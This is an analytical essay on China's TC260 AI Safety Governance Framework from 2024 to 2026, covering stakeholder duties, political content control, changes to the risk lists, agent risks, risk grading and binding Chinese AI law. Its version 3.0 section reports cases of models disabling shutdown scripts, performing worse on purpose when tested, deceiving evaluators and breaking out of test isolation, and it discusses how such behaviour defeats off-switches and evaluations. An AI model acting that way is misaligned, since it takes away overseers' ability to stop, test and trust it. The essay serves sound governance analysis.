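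TC260 came closer to a real division of labour in September 2026. Principle 1.3 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for clear safety duties for model and algorithm developers, service providers and users. It then lists three ways of getting them to meet those duties: government supervision (zhengfu jianguan, 政府监管), industry self-discipline (hangye zilü, 行业自律) and public oversight (shehui jiandu, 社会监督), though only government supervision comes with the power to compel anyone.

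A year earlier, the State Council's Opinions had called for government "guidance" and left out the public. TC260's Framework uses a stronger word, "supervision". The difference between the institutions explains the change of wording at least as well as a stricter official attitude would. The Opinions are mainly a growth plan under the NDRC, while the Framework comes from a committee under the CAC, whose job is supervision.

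Gongzhi gongxiang, the phrase that sounds most like shared power, is the title of principle 1.4 and concerns relations between countries. TC260 wants states to align their strategies, rules and technical standards, and to use WAICO and similar platforms. The first version of the Framework had a similar principle, which Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) rendered as "opening up to cooperation for joint governance". An introduction to the European edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) describes its aim as coordinated effort by governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals. In 2025 the official statement on version 2.0, which Geopolitechs reproduced, referred to a "collaborative governance model" across borders, sectors and industries. These descriptions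 invite broad participation but assign no participant a specific task.

The state broadcaster China National Radio described the 2026 arrangement in more practical terms. Its report on the main points of version 3.0, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), lists five parts: government supervision, "main responsibility" for companies (qiye zhuze, 企业主责), industry self-discipline, public oversight and international cooperation. Companies should build safety into a product's design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal. A company first assesses its own system, a third party then verifies the result, and regulators re-check and carry out spot checks.

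The table below combines principle 1.3 with the details in China National Radio's report. It also includes the registration of public chatbots, which is a separate legal requirement, and the complaint channels in the 2023 rules on generative AI.

| Actor | Duty | Instrument | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and algorithm developers | Build safety into design and development | Self-assessment, third-party checks, guidance on research and development | None in the Framework |
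| Service providers | Keep products safe from launch to withdrawal, and handle incidents | Self-assessment, third-party checks, internal rules, registration of public chatbots | None in the Framework, but a public chatbot cannot legally launch without registration |
| Users | Use systems safely | Guidance on access and use | None in the Framework |
| Government | Write rules, improve standards, monitor and evaluate | Re-checks, spot checks, supervised trials | None in the Framework, though agencies answer to their superiors |
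| Industry bodies | Encourage self-discipline and share knowledge | Case collections, incident notices, industry-written standards | None in the Framework |
| The public | Watch for problems | Complaints and reports to companies and regulators | None in the Framework |

The last column is nearly empty because the Framework is not binding. TC260 uses the verb yashi (压实), literally "to press down until firm", for the duties of the parties concerned. In official Chinese, the verb means making sure that people cannot pass a responsibility on to someone else, which the Framework can encourage but not enforce.

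The three groups with duties also overlap. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model, offers it to customers and uses it to screen loans is developer, provider and user at once. AI agents make responsibility even harder to divide. If an agent deletes a customer's files while carrying out a vague instruction, the fault may lie with the model, the company that gave the agent too many permissions, or the customer. TC260 has separate guidance for developing, deploying, operating and using AI, and the part on use is the longest. The guidance is useful but does not settle how to divide the blame after an accident.

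### How internet governance differs

The best-known multi-stakeholder system runs the internet's technical core. At a United Nations summit in Tunis in 2005, governments defined internet governance as the work of governments, business and civil society "in their respective roles". China is therefore not alone in giving each group a role, but its approach differs in who makes the final decision.

ICANN, the California non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, has a board whose voting members come mainly from business, technical and user communities. Governments sit on an advisory committee, whose advice the board must take seriously but can reject. Engineers write many of the internet's basic protocols at another body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, where anyone can join a working group and decisions depend on rough consensus. Government officials can take part like anyone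 else, but they have no veto. Large companies can pay engineers to attend meetings, while ordinary users rarely turn up, so these bodies are less equal than their rules suggest, though they can still make decisions that a powerful government dislikes.

Nothing similar exists in Chinese AI governance. Companies and institutes sit on TC260's drafting groups, but no outside member can overrule the CAC. Beijing has long preferred an internet governed by states, with others in supporting roles. In a 2015 speech at Wuzhen, Xi said that cyberspace governance should make use of governments, international organisations, internet companies, technical communities, non-governmental bodies and individual citizens. The 2024 Framework lists very similar participants. The language of shared AI governance probably comes more from China's internet diplomacy than from ICANN.

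### Who may write a standard, criticise, complain or sue

One measure of the parties' power is what they can do when they disagree with the state or with each other.

Companies are well represented in writing standards. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted version 3.0 with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, though the only two participants Xinhua names are the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. TC260's draft guide to the safe use of AI (January 2026) names 22 participants. Sixteen are ministry centres, state institutes, state-backed laboratories and two state-owned banks. The other six are the technology companies Volcano Engine (part of ByteDance), Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. The list includes no consumer association, trade union or independent advocacy group. Outsiders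 could comment on the published draft, but they did not help write it.

Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry bodies can also bring users and security companies together to write "group standards", some of which may later become industry or national standards. This gives companies with technical knowledge a way to influence standards, but it favours organisations that the state has already allowed to register and that have staff to spare.

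Executives can also press their views at the annual meetings of the legislature and its advisory body. In March 2026 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, warned of "hacker agents". Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of its competitor Qi-Anxin, said that AI with superhuman abilities could escape human control. Both men and a delegate from China Telecom wanted more AI in cyber defence, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The warnings may well be right, but Zhou's and Qi's companies sell the kind of defence they recommended.

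TC260's scheme includes third-party verification, but reporting to a company or regulator is different from publishing a critical evaluation for the public. Chinese critics have sometimes changed policy, as they did with arguments about delivery workers' conditions and, after the first draft of the generative AI rules, about what the technology could do. A Chinese institute would run a much greater risk if it published a study of how models censor questions about Xinjiang or Taiwan.

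The 2023 generative AI rules require providers to set up complaint channels and allow users to report violations to the authorities. In practice, "public oversight" mostly means this kind of reporting. It can be valuable because users see failures that testing missed, but the people who complain have no part in deciding what happens next.

People can sue a company that has harmed them, but suing on behalf of the public is harder. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, when a company violates many people's data rights, prosecutors, consumer organisations specified by law, and organisations designated by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may bring a case. The CAC therefore helps decide who can sue. Anyone who thinks the CAC's own AI rules are too weak has even fewer options, because Chinese courts do not hear direct challenges to departmental rules.

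Companies can therefore influence the rules early, and individuals can sometimes get a remedy afterwards. Neither can force the state to prioritize a danger.

### When safety includes political control

China Media Project doubts that Chinese and foreign developers mean the same thing by safety. Its evidence includes the list of 31 risks in the CAC's standard for generative AI and a set of sample test questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped create. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month, and the sample gives an idea of what developers are expected to test for. The sample questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research or public art as a possible form of extremism.

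China Media Project then tested three Chinese chatbots. It asked them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a topic that would fall under "undermining national unity" in the sample questions. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model suggested some, but also recommended official initiatives. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model replied that there was no such process.

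This was a small test of three models on a few questions. The sample questions were sold as a supplement to the standard and are not part of it. Still, the answers are what one would expect if developers had trained their models to pass such questions. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 had also contributed to the standard, so they knew what the authorities meant by safety when they signed.

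For a Chinese developer, "main responsibility" for safety therefore includes responsibility for censorship. Science and Technology Daily linked the two by recommending that developers use reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) to build core socialist values into their models. This would be unnecessary if the government wanted only to prevent dangerous accidents.

The objection is weaker for the other risks on the list, since some of them match international ones. A company can test its model both for forbidden opinions and for help with cyberattacks. The two aims may compete for staff and money, but they can also share testing and registration systems. Which aim takes priority depends on which failures stop a product from launching, whatever the order of the list. If a model can be launched after helping an amateur with a dangerous pathogen but not after discussing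 Taiwan too freely, political safety comes first.

### The Chinese case for state leadership

Chinese officials and experts have a reasonable argument for putting the state in charge. According to the experts in China National Radio's report, AI risks often cross regions and industries, so nobody can deal with them alone. A fault in a popular model could affect banks, hospitals and factories at the same time, and different ministries oversee them. Unlike a voluntary forum, a central authority can make all of them share warnings and take the same precautions, even if a company would rather keep an embarrassing failure quiet.

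Speed is another part of the case. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies argues that regulators can "run alongside" the technology by revising their methods as it changes and using sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies may make mistakes. TC260 has updated its Framework every year. Lu Wei, vice-chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, saw version 2.0 as a move from reacting to problems towards preventing them. Lu denied that this would hold companies back, saying that high-level security safeguards innovation (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*).

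But the coordination is not yet very good, even by official accounts. Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China still lacked regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak model safeguards. Wang also wanted better coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information protection. The CAC has regulated both areas for years, and a central authority should have the greatest advantage there.

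Some Chinese scholars describe a looser arrangement than the official texts do. Yao and Zhu (2026), in *Global AI Governance*, divide the participants into states, international organisations, technology companies and the public. These groups interact through rule-making, pooled resources and public debate. Rules shape what each group can do, which shapes what people understand and expect, and public reactions then influence the rules. Yao and Zhu, whose paper appeared on Fudan University's website, think that governance is moving from "unilateral regulation" by states towards "negotiated co-governance". According to a Chinese summary of the paper, the traditional state-centred model is in difficulty.

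This is closer to the internet meaning of "multi-stakeholder" than anything in the AI Plus Opinions. But it describes global governance, where no government can give orders to all the others, so it is weaker evidence of how Beijing treats companies at home. Even here, the public mainly contributes reactions. Scientists do not appear as a separate group, although they are often the first to notice a new danger and may disagree with both their government and their employer.

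Other Chinese academics worry about the drawbacks of a strong state role. *“十五五”时期中国人工智能产业的战略矛盾与治理路径* (2026), a study of strategic tensions in the Chinese AI industry, warns that state direction can crowd out other investment and lock companies into established approaches. It also describes a regulatory dilemma in which strict rules can scare off innovators, while slow ones let risks build up. The study is about industrial policy, but the same concern applies to safety research. If officials favor a few methods and institutes, they may coordinate research effectively but choose the wrong method.

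The state also has a conflict of interest, which none of these arguments resolves, because it supervises its own use of AI. Under the AI Plus Opinions, officials are to use AI in policing, government services and the control of online information. This makes police forces and ministries users of AI in the sense of principle 1.3, with safety duties of their own, and another part of the same state supervises them. Public oversight would be the natural check on a faulty police AI system, but the people affected may not know that AI was involved, and their complaints go back to the government.

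## How the official list of AI risks changed from 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published an edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and suggests remedies, every September since 2024. The three editions have much the same structure, so comparing them is the best way to date changes in what Chinese regulators and their technical advisers worry about. Loss of control was the last risk on the list in 2024, but by 2026 it appeared in the preface, the principles and the description of how models can go wrong.

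### Who writes the list, and why companies read it

TC260 gets substantial outside help drafting the Framework. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements of the 2025 edition include influential technical bodies close to the government, research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, also describes joint work with professional institutions and leading companies. Some of the companies that would have to pay to prevent the listed risks therefore had a say in the list. This makes the Framework better evidence of a shared view than an essay by one worried scientist, although outsiders can't tell who argued for which line.

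The Framework is voluntary. It matters mainly because TC260 also writes technical standards and moves quickly from the Framework to those standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the Framework. By that October, some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were final and in force. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary risk management guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into binding standards and regulation much faster. But labelling was an easy case because the CAC already wanted to control synthetic content, so the speed of that work is weak evidence of how soon a standard on deceptive models might follow.

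Regulators can also use the text directly. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 is a ruler for measuring companies, and that companies that follow it will earn their users' trust. Satisfying regulators is probably a stronger incentive than earning users' trust, because a company needs the regulator's cooperation to launch a public chatbot, and few of its customers will read a standards document.

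Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the Framework was mainly for a domestic audience, even though the first two editions came with official English translations and TC260 had tied the project to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative from the start. TC260 released version 2.0 at the CAC's yearly Cybersecurity Week, and a week later Chinese diplomats took a different AI proposal to the United Nations. The first edition had also led to standards in China, which would not have been necessary if the Framework were mostly for show abroad. Version 3.0 is slightly harder to judge because the Framework now has readers both in China and abroad, as its drafters surely know. TC260 again released it at Cybersecurity Week, this time in Jinan, but the foreign ministry cited it to reporters the next day, and Concordia AI headlined its brief on the text with what it "tells us before Xi meets Trump".

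### Version 1.0: the last risk on the list

The September 2024 edition had only two classes of risk. TC260 listed 13 inherent risks, such as biased algorithms and leaks of training data, and 13 risks from applying AI. It sorted the risks from applying AI into risks to cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics.

Loss of control was the third of three "ethical" risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. TC260 titled the entry "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" and wrote one sentence on it, saying that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Developers would not have known how to act on this entry. Testers can check whether a model copies itself, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness, and the sentence does not explain why a system would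 seek power.

TC260's recommended remedies were not much help either. For ethical risks, it recommended filtering training data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination. It also recommended efficient emergency controls on AI used in government, critical infrastructure and anything that affects public safety. Such controls would be useful in many accidents, but less so against a model that had already copied itself to other people's computers.

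The list also came to cover weapons in more detail. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The usual Western category, CBRN, includes radiological weapons instead of missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. In this case the remedies fit the risk. TC260 says developers should keep sensitive weapons-related data out of training sets, and providers should be able to trace what customers end up using a system for.

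Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* said version 1.0 gave "substantial treatment" to frontier risks. This is generous by length, since loss of control and weapons of mass destruction took up two of the 26 entries. It is fairer in comparison with TC260's own draft standard for generative AI, which had left such risks out only four months earlier.

Alongside its risk list, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) made a bolder proposal to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold, as well as systems used in particular sectors. China's existing registry covered algorithms that could sway or mobilise the public. A capability threshold would also cover powerful models that the public never uses, such as one that a laboratory uses only for biology. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, so the idea remained a suggestion.

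### Version 2.0: a principle, a third class and grades

In September 2025 TC260 added a fifth principle, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), to the original four. This moved shikong (loss of control) from the end of the risk list to the front of the document. A new appendix on trustworthy AI also begins with shikong. According to Sheehan and Singer, it calls for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations TC260 recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a limit, and one-click control lets a person stop it immediately.

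TC260 also created the third class, for the wider effects of AI on society. It called these "derivative" risks in English, and the 2026 edition mostly uses "secondary". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists job losses, pressure on energy and other resources, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation. TC260 had already included discrimination and employment under ethics in 2024, so only their classification was new.

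The passage on jobs changed in substance. In 2024 TC260 worried that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education", which sounds more like a concern about social order than about unemployment. In 2025 it wrote plainly of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". It also warned that people who rely on AI could lose the ability to learn, do research and create for themselves, and that users could become emotionally dependent on human-like systems.

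On weapons, TC260 added its warning about loss of control over dangerous knowledge. For example, extremists might get the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgement that modern models inevitably take in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training. But the main remedy they quote is still to exclude sensitive data from training, which would not stop a model from finding the same material in a document library or on the web when it answers a question. Checks on what the model retrieves and writes would also be needed.

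Version 2.0 also added the risks of open models, which anyone may download and alter. Sheehan and Singer consider it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks. It warned that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" from an open base. TC260 had already warned in 2024 that security flaws in foundation models pass to the models that others build from them, but it had not connected the problem with openness. Version 2.0 did so at a time when Chinese companies were giving away most of their best models. As Sheehan and Singer note, it offered little remedy beyond stating that assessments of how flaws spread "should be strengthened".

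Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, presents extreme risks as one of the most important updates in version 2.0 in a Chinese explainer of the document. In Sheehan and Singer's translation, Hong credits version 2.0 with bringing "existential risks" into policy considerations, and gives AI-designed weapons and uncontrollable behaviour as examples. TC260 had listed both a year earlier, so this overstates the change, but Hong is right that they gained importance. Nothing else in the 2024 document depended on its sentence about loss of control, whereas by 2025 a principle, an appendix and a set of remedies depended on that risk.

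Sheehan and Singer are more cautious. They note that the document covers nearly thirty risks without making clear which ones the Party would put first. They think Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk, in words and in practice. The technical detail encourages them, because officials who only wanted to sound responsible would not need to work out countermeasures. Their reading is sensible, although the reference to "circuit breakers" does not yet provide much detail.

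Other evidence from the following months suggests that official opinion had not settled. A week after version 2.0, TC260 issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies that did not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. CAICT then published a report that acknowledged the danger of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that the government had moved AI safety much higher on its agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it".

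### Version 3.0: reported behaviour

In the preface to the September 2026 edition, TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. Recursive improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round, so people would have less and less time to test each generation before the next one arrived. TC260 calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human "prediction and control" (预判和掌控). The 2024 edition had placed uncontrollable AI "in the future". The 2026 edition still leaves open whether AI will become uncontrollable, but describes its self-acceleration as already under way.

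This is very close to Zheng Nanning's warning at WAIC in July 2025 about AI that controls its own training, so a concern raised at a conference is now part of an official text. The resemblance doesn't prove that Zheng influenced the drafters, since many researchers share the concern.

Influence from above is easier to trace. The preface refers to the four "questions of the times" about AI, evidently the ones that opened Xi's Shanghai speech in July. The principle on preventing loss of control now repeats the measures Xi listed (laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response) and his request that AI always remain under human control. Xi's speechwriters had apparently taken "inherent and secondary risks" from TC260 two months earlier, but because TC260 took these sentences from Xi, they are poor evidence of what the technical experts themselves think. The experts' own addition to the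 principle seems to be the priority it gives to agents that behave uncontrollably.

TC260 lists "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期) among the inherent risks. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

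The 2024 list of risks inherent in models and algorithms covered opacity, bias, fragility, theft and tampering, false output, and attacks with misleading inputs. In each case a system fails or an outsider interferes with it. A model that breaks into a server to finish its assignment does not fit either description, because it pursues its task too well and ignores limits that its developers took for granted. TC260 can explain this without assuming that the model is self-aware. Another entry in the same group is the risk that models may not internalise safety rules because their "safety alignment" during training was insufficient. The technical committee is clearly worried about alignment, although Arcesati doubted that China's leaders were.

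Moving such behaviour into the inherent class also makes responsibility for it clearer, because a developer can be expected to find and fix a flaw in its model, while no one in particular is responsible for wider effects on society. TC260 still mentions escape from human control among secondary risks, so the responsibility doesn't fall on developers alone. But Arcesati's suggestion that Xi's phrase "inherent risks" could refer to misaligned models looks more plausible after September than it did in July.

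A box in the text gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports:

- Some models received an instruction to shut down and kept working, after changing or disabling the script that would have stopped them.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test, and then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done, to get a better assessment.
- Models trying to raise their test scores used flaws in the test environment to break out of isolation and enter real systems outside.

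TC260 names no model, company or country. The third example fits the OpenAI accident that Zhong Yan retold on *Qiushi*'s website in July, but TC260 doesn't draw Zhong's lesson about American capitalism. An intrusion into a real company's servers is harder to dismiss than a refusal to shut down in an artificial experiment, which may depend heavily on how the researchers worded the task. TC260 doesn't describe the experiment's conditions or say how often the refusal occurred.

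These examples also expose problems with the remedies of 2025. One-click control works only if the model does not interfere with it, and a pre-release test is useful only if the model does not hide what it can do. TC260 writes that such behaviour poses new challenges to people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and to the effectiveness of safety evaluations. An engineer could put the off switch on separate hardware that the model cannot reach, but there is no equally simple fix for an evaluation that the model recognises as a test.

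### Agents, robots and cyberattacks

Most of the other changes in version 3.0 follow from the spread of AI agents. Wen Yuheng, in the English version of the interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), explains that online systems used to reflect what happened in the physical world. Now agents act online and the effects reach the physical world. TC260 divides their risks into four groups:

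- Identity and permissions. Someone may steal an agent's credentials or impersonate it, or its owner may give it access it does not need.
- Reasoning and planning. The agent may misunderstand its instructions or drift away from them, or an attacker may replace its goal.
- Use of tools. An attacker may tamper with the software that the agent calls on, or with the answers it gets back.
- Memory. The agent may store things it should not, remember them wrongly, or act on memories that an attacker has planted.

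These are mostly security problems, and ordinary engineering can reduce many of them. For example, an AI travel agent that can book flights but cannot read the customer's medical files can do limited damage if someone hijacks it.

For robots and other "embodied" AI, TC260 first lists errors of perception. A change of light or a deliberately misleading signal can make a machine misjudge where something is, and a wrong decision by the underlying model can then injure a person. TC260 also lists people's emotional dependence on care robots, and accidents where no one can establish who is responsible. The last group of risks concerns machines that work together. If hundreds of warehouse robots share the same coordination protocol, a fault in one can spread and stop them all.

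Cyberattack is now a separate class of risk. In 2024 TC260 had described AI as a tool that helps attackers guess passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails. The 2026 text keeps this concern and adds that an attacker can now give orders in ordinary language and leave the AI to carry out a complex operation. Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may fail structurally. Zhao Jingwu likewise argues in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a *Legal Daily* article on the cybersecurity duties that come with agents, that an agent can look for weaknesses without tiring, while the defenders still depend on human labour.

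TC260 adds that uneven development of AI upsets the balance of cybersecurity capabilities. It doesn't say whose capabilities, but the concern is consistent with Chen Yixin's essay of the same month, which warned about American models and China's infrastructure.

The third cyber risk is that an agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack by itself, carry out the attack and, in a severe case, cause a large incident without warning. According to a second box, this can happen because developers give agents access to networks, programs and files. If isolation and monitoring are too weak, a strange piece of reasoning can turn directly into action. With this entry, AI conduct outside human control appears in all three of the Framework's risk classes. It is an inherent risk when a model deceives its testers, an application risk when an agent attacks a network, and a secondary risk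 when society as a whole can no longer direct AI.

TC260 was following government policy on agents as much as leading it. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued an implementation document on agents in May 2026, four months before version 3.0. By early December, according to Zhao Jingwu, the Party's central commission for cybersecurity had published a national plan that calls for better assessment and registration of agents, models that run on users' own devices, and human-like companion services. The Framework supplied a vocabulary for this work but did not start it.

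The appendices show the same priority. In the Chinese text, the risk management framework for agents runs to nine pages, grading to three and the basic criteria for trustworthy AI to two, according to the table of contents.

### Grading a shop's agent and a power grid's agent

Version 1.0 only proposed grading AI systems. In 2025 TC260 introduced grades for risks, based on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. SESEC lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors, and China National Radio reports that it emphasizes matching measures to the level of risk more than earlier editions did.

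Two invented cases show how the method might work. The grades are illustrations, not official rulings.

Suppose an online shop with 50,000 customers uses an agent to answer questions and pay refunds of up to 200 yuan. The scenario is ordinary commerce, where a mistake may lose money or reveal an address, and the shop can usually correct it. The agent can plan a few steps, but staff handle larger refunds. The scale is also small, so the risk seems low or moderate. Sensible measures would include a refund limit, a log of the agent's actions and a way to reach a person.

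Suppose an agent balances electricity supply for a province of 40 million people and can switch power lines without waiting for approval. The scenario is critical infrastructure, where a wrong decision could cut power to hospitals. The agent acts faster than its operators can check its decisions, and everyone in the province depends on it. The risk would be at least major, and extremely serious if operators could not take over by hand. Reasonable measures would include long trials in simulation, a separate control system that the agent cannot alter, and regular practice in running the grid without it.

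If a platform with 500 million users adopted the shop's agent and let it change account details, its grade should rise to considerable or higher, because one stolen credential could expose a large part of the population. If the grid's agent could only advise human operators, its grade should fall, though probably not by much, because tired operators tend to accept advice that has been right many times before.

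Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 grading system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that TC260 leaves each sector's regulators to adapt it. This makes sense because an energy regulator knows more about blackouts than a standards committee does, but two regulators may grade the same agent differently. Wen Yuheng prefers a balance between safety and innovation that shifts over time, with stricter measures as people identify more serious risks. An official researcher quoted by China National Radio wants tests to change as the technology does. A grade would then have to expire whenever the agent received a new model or new permissions.

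Grading applications has a more serious weakness. The shop and the grid could use the same underlying model, and if that model can help design a pathogen, the shop's agent might give people access to that ability, even though selling shoes is harmless. The "level of intelligence" factor should account for this, but only if the assessor considers everything the model can do, not just what the shop uses it for. The assessor also has to trust the tests, and TC260's own box describes models that perform badly on purpose, which would receive too low a grade. The capability threshold proposed in 2024 would at least have dealt with the first problem, since it did not depend on how a customer used the model.

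### The three editions compared

The table gives leading passages from each edition on six subjects, and does not include every mention.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future possibility, last among the ethical risks | In the title of a new principle; circuit breakers and final human decisions as remedies | Self-improvement in the preface; deceptive and disobedient behaviour among inherent risks |
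| CBRN | Non-experts could make and use weapons; keep sensitive data out of training | Extremists could obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval | Opening principles refer to catastrophic risks and human survival |
| Cyberattack | People misuse AI to attack; automatic cyber weapons | Still no class of its own | A separate class, including attacks that an agent begins by itself |
| Open weights | Flaws pass from foundation models to later ones | Flaws spread through open models; criminals can train malicious ones | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
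| Agents | No separate class | No separate class | Four groups of risks and a long appendix |
| Jobs | Changing views of employment | Falling demand for traditional labour | Effects on the structure of society |

The clearest change on catastrophic risk is in TC260's principles. In 2024 TC260 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026 it had added threats to "human survival and development" and called for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks. China's AI regulator also flagged risks from AI in biology, together with loss of control, according to the headline of a Concordia AI brief of 10 September.

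The entry on open models in version 3.0 is more balanced than it may appear in the table. TC260 first gives the drawbacks of closed models, where the company alone sets the safety rules and outsiders can hardly audit them. These drawbacks are real, though pointing them out also suits China, whose developers have made their name with open models.

### What has not changed

Development still comes first. In its 2024 principles, TC260 said to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and in the 2026 version it calls development the first task (第一要务). It has also strengthened this emphasis by adding regulatory sandboxes, with room for mistakes, to its first principle. It doesn't say what should happen if making a model safer requires delaying its release.

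Content control has also remained on the list through every revision. Version 1.0 listed threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI in "cognitive warfare", which included interference in other countries' internal affairs. Sheehan and Singer found the same focus in 2025. In version 3.0, "illegal information" appears even in the technical entries on attacks against models and on bad training data. Under Chinese rules that category includes political speech, so a developer who works through the inherent risks will deal with prohibited statements about Taiwan as well as models that deceive their testers.

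The complaint about foreign technology controls has also persisted. Since the first edition, TC260 has accused unnamed countries of maliciously disrupting the global AI supply chain. In 2024 it was worried about losing access to chips, software and tools, and in 2026 it added services. Both editions list this as an inherent safety risk, although American export rules are not a flaw in the technology. Its inclusion reflects the older meaning of "controllable", as freedom from dependence on foreigners. It also makes the list harder to use as a shared text with Washington, even though American researchers would agree with almost all of the text on shutdown and deception.

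## Which safety duties are binding law

TC260's Framework contains many recommendations for developers but no penalties for ignoring them. Enforceable duties mostly concern services the public uses. A company must file a chatbot with the government before launch, keep banned content out of its answers, label synthetic media and protect children. None of the main instruments below requires a developer to test whether a model deceives its evaluators, copies itself or could help someone make a biological weapon.

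| Instrument | Who is bound | Main duty | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | Providers of public services in mainland China | Assess and file the service; prevent illegal output | In force 15 August 2023 | Warning or correction order, then suspension; fines under higher laws |
| Labelling measures | AI services, platforms, app stores, users | Mark synthetic content | In force 1 September 2025 | Those in existing laws |
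| Cybersecurity Law, AI clause | The state | Support AI, improve ethics rules and monitoring | In force 1 January 2026 | None for developers |
| AI ethics review measures | Universities, institutes, companies | Review projects before they start | Issued 2 April 2026 | Light, unless a higher law applies |
| Companion rules | Providers of emotional AI companions | Protect minors; step in when a user is in danger | In force 15 July 2026 | Light, unless a higher law applies |
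| Joint document on agents | Mainly government bodies | Guide the development and use of agents | Issued May 2026 | None of its own |
| Supreme People's Court opinion | Courts, and so the parties to lawsuits | Decide who pays for harm | Autumn 2026 | Damages |

The penalties are light because most of these texts are ministry rules. Under China's law on administrative penalties, a ministry acting on its own authority can set only warnings, public criticism and small fines, which the State Council caps at 100,000 yuan in most cases. Larger fines require a higher-ranking law. The CAC used such laws in 2022 to fine the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for cybersecurity and data offences. For a large AI developer, losing permission to run its chatbot would matter far more than a fine under the AI rules alone.

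### One chatbot from training to release

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a language model and wants to offer it as a public chatbot.

1. The company trains the model. It needs no licence, but it must use lawful data, and its ethics committee must review the project first.
2. It decides who will use the model. The 2023 measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a model that stays inside the company or a laboratory needs no filing.
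3. The company, or a firm it hires, assesses the service against the national standard for generative AI, with its bank of test questions and samples of its training data.
4. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, together with the test questions, a list of blocked keywords, the rules its data labellers followed and the user agreement. Officials try out the model themselves and pass the case to the CAC in Beijing.
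5. When the CAC accepts the filing, the company publishes its filing number and opens the service. It also enters the algorithm in the older registry within ten working days of launch.
6. Once the chatbot is running, the company labels its output and handles complaints. If the chatbot produces something illegal, the company must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

In practice, the filing works much like a licence, because officials can ask for changes and the company has to wait. Its Chinese name, bei'an (备案), suggests something weaker, that a company simply notifies the government. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had accepted filings for 346 services.

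The national standard does not include tests for dangerous capabilities. *AI Safety in China #21*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that the final version, like TC260's draft, kept to current harms. Such tests would fit most easily into the self-assessment, where the company already has to ask the model thousands of questions. The company could add questions about pathogens and have the model attempt a cyberattack in a closed environment. Provincial officials could then repeat some of these tests.

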